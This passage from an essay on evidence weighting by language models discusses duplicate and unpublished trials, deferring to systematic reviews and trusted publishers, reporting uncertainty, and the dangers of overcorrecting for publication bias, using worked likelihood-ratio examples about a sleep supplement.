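The model also has to match papers to trials correctly. *How publish-or-perish culture drives evidence fragmentation in oncology* lists clues, including registration numbers, recruitment periods, sample sizes and shared authors. Treating one trial as several, or several as one, distorts the weight the model gives the evidence. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four small models the same 160 words of evidence as either one record or four. Splitting one source into four records raised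 the probability of the supported answer by 10 to 33 percentage points, while merging four sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points.

When several reports share a source, taking their majority view is better than keeping only the earliest. Shao and colleagues calculated the error of several rules for combining reports. When reports from the same source had a correlation of 0.3, using only the earliest report gave a mean squared error of 0.024. Treating every report as independent gave 0.009, and giving each source one vote, decided by the majority of its reports, gave 0.005.

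### Deferring to trusted sources

A model could avoid these calculations by relying on people who have already assessed the evidence. Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues made an early proposal of this kind in *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023). They define trusted source alignment as a model's tendency to agree with trusted publishers when a question is controversial or uncertain. To measure it, they collected 20,871 claims that journalists had fact-checked for publishers certified by the International Fact-Checking Network.

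Bashlovkina and colleagues tested three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 on claims with a clear verdict of true or false. The smallest model scored 51% (guessing would score 50%) and the largest scored 80%. The middle model scored only two points higher with search results in the prompt than with the date and country. These models are now old, but the researchers' definition of trusted source alignment is still useful because it separates agreement with trusted publishers from truth, and they acknowledge that even trusted publishers make mistakes.

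In medicine, the obvious source to defer to is a recent systematic review. Reviewers can write to researchers, obtain unpublished data and spend months matching papers to trials, none of which a model can do while a user waits. Deferring to the US Preventive Services Task Force would have given the right answer on vitamin E and heart disease, where counting the articles that cited the original studies gave the wrong one.

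Systematic reviewers can miss the same things as other readers. In 2014, *Clinical trials registries are under-utilized in the conduct of systematic reviews* reported that only 35% of a sample of reviews in leading medical journals had searched a trial registry. When reviewers did search one, they found completed but unpublished studies about half the time. *Duplicate publication of articles used in meta-analysis in Korea* found that 6.9% of meta-analyses by Korean authors included duplicate publications.

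Reviews can also include trials that journals have retracted. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* identified 847 publications that had combined evidence from such trials. In 38% of them, at least one trial had been retracted before the review came out. Cochrane reviews accounted for 17% of the affected meta-analyses that the researchers tried to reproduce, so even reviews from a highly respected publisher need checking.

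A model that defers to trusted publishers has no guidance on the many questions that lack a recent review. It also needs a way to verify that a source is genuine. Kawada and Kellis found that naming a source changed how much weight models gave a message, even when nothing confirmed that the message came from that source. A shop could exploit this by attributing its claims to a medical agency.

### Reporting the disagreement

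The fourth policy is to tell the user what the answer depends on. This works best when a few identifiable facts would change the conclusion, as they would for the supplement. Asked whether it improves sleep, a model could answer:

> It might, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The twelve favourable papers describe only five trials. Four other registered trials have not reported results, and unreported trials have often found no benefit. I think there is about a 40% chance that it works. If all four found no benefit, that falls to about 20%. If none of them took place, it rises to about 97%. The chance would also be much higher if the five trials reported the outcomes they had planned to measure, which I have not been able to confirm.

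This answer gives both a best estimate and a range. A range alone would be little help to someone deciding whether to buy the supplement, and a model could use one to avoid every difficult question. Zhang and colleagues call this kind of avoidance "passive equivocation" and designed their biomedical benchmark to test for it.

Models can also be too ready to pick a side. One experiment in *Whose Facts Win?* included "Can't be answered" as an option when neither of the conflicting tables had a named source, but 8 of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10%. Repetition can make a cautious model overconfident. When Metales and colleagues allowed Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "Unsure", it gave that answer for 89% of false claims after one report but only 41% after three copies.

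A range is misleading if one end has almost no support. A model that reported disagreement about whether smoking causes cancer would give a handful of dissenters the same standing as thousands of studies. The width of the range should reflect specific uncertainties, such as the four missing trials, and not merely the fact that some people disagree.

The policies work best together. A model could start with a recent systematic review and check whether the reviewers searched registries and removed retracted trials. If no such review exists, it could count trials and estimate what is missing. It could then give the result with a range that reflects what it could not find out. For an undisputed date or boiling point, following the majority is quicker and nearly always right.

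### Objections to discounting

As long as studies detect real effects more often than they report false ones, selective publication can lower a favourable paper's likelihood ratio to 1 but no further. A paper with a ratio of 1 isn't evidence for or against the claim. To conclude that the claim is false, a reader needs contrary results or good reason to believe that some are missing. A reader who forgets this could come to distrust the motives of every paid researcher, and so reject the safety of vaccines or the human causes of climate change.

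Both examples also have plenty of evidence to which the suspicion doesn't apply. Publicly funded researchers in many countries have searched medical records for harm from vaccines. In 2021, several governments restricted AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine after reports of rare blood clots, so unwelcome findings can reach the public quickly. Evidence for climate change comes from thermometers, satellites, ocean measurements and ice cores, and fossil fuel companies had the money and the motive to publish any serious case against it. Critics can also have motives, such as selling an alternative treatment, and a fair model would give their claims less weight for the same reason.

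Blanket scepticism can lead a model to reject more true claims. When Bashlovkina and colleagues phrased their question as a doubtful user might, the middle-sized PaLM 2 model rejected 44% of true claims, compared with 33% for a neutral question. Igoe and colleagues found that leading models were already underconfident about the biological hypotheses in their benchmark. Telling such models to be more suspicious in general could make their answers worse.

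Companies often run good trials, as defenders of industry research point out. The Cochrane review of sponsorship found that company-funded trials were as good as others on most measures of quality and better on blinding, so a model should discount their results only modestly on average. Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that a product worked. If false positives accounted for all of that difference, a 5% false positive rate would rise to about 6.4%, and the likelihood ratio of a positive result from a trial with 80% power would fall from 16 to 12.6. A positive result from an independent trial with only 20% power has a ratio of 4, so a large company trial can easily be better evidence than a small independent one. A model should still check what the company compared its product with.

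Deciding who should rate the sources is harder. *Whose Facts Win?* notes that no ranking of sources suits every context and that lobbyists can capture institutions. Bashlovkina and colleagues would prefer a consensus of publishers to certification by one organisation. A panel of models would help less than its size suggests. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that 16 model judges provided about as much evidence as 4.7 independent ones.

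Refusing to rate sources gives the most influence to whoever publishes the most. Ashkinaze and colleagues note that different methods of scoring news sites give broadly similar results. In their survey of 299 American users of language models, most agreed that a model should change its answer more for a reliable source.

Rating individual studies instead of publishers would make the ratings easier to dispute. *Kurate* (Vowels and Cummins, 2026) describes a system that grades a study using its paper, registration and protocol, and links each judgment to the passage it is based on. A researcher who disagrees with a grade can point to the passage and explain why. Someone still has to decide what counts as good evidence, but readers can see that decision.

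A model can also correct for the same bias twice. Suppose it learns from the registry that four supplement trials were null and includes them in its calculation, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.9. If it also discounts the five positive trials on the assumption that nine out of ten null results are missing, the ratio falls to about 0.017. The probability that the supplement works drops from 18% to 0.4%, although the model has learned nothing new.

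A model can also discount published results too heavily when a field has reformed. De Vries and colleagues found that researchers published recent negative antidepressant trials as stand-alone articles more often than older ones, so the discount that suits older trials would be too large for recent ones. Before discounting, a model should check when researchers ran the trials and whether a review has already corrected for missing results.

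### When volume deserves trust

A large number of favourable papers is good evidence for a claim when so many would be unlikely if the claim were false. Several signs suggest that this condition holds, and each corresponds to a quantity in the calculation.

The first is that researchers used different methods, which makes them less likely to share a mistake. If the errors in the five positive supplement trials had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they all used the same unreliable sleep diary, the trials would be worth about 1.7 independent ones, and their combined likelihood ratio would be about 5 instead of 135. With a correlation of 0.1, it would be about 33. Models may underweight this kind of evidence. Igoe and colleagues found that all the models they tested underweighted results from different drugs that work through the same mechanism.

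Volume is also stronger evidence if an unfavourable result would have been published. The five trials have a combined ratio of 135 if journals publish every result, but only about 2.5 if nine out of ten null results go unpublished. To judge whether null results get published, a model can look for some on the same question in the same journals, or for a funder that requires publication.

Registration reveals how many trials began and makes it harder to change a trial's main outcome afterwards, but only if it happens before the trial starts. Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues (2016), in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, note that many researchers register trials late or not at all.

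Agreement between parties with opposed interests can be especially strong evidence. Suppose the maker of a competing sleep remedy tests the supplement, with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, and would publish any null result but only one in ten positive ones. Given that it publishes a result, a positive one has a likelihood ratio of about 55. Because the publication bias works against the claim, a favourable paper from this maker is stronger evidence than one from a neutral source.

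Successful replication is the most direct sign that a claim is true, particularly if the researchers commit to publishing whatever they find. Suppose all four missing supplement trials were null, which leaves an 18% chance that the supplement works. One new registered trial with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate would raise that chance to 78% if it found a benefit and lower it to about 5% if it didn't. Another review of the same five trials would leave it at 18%.
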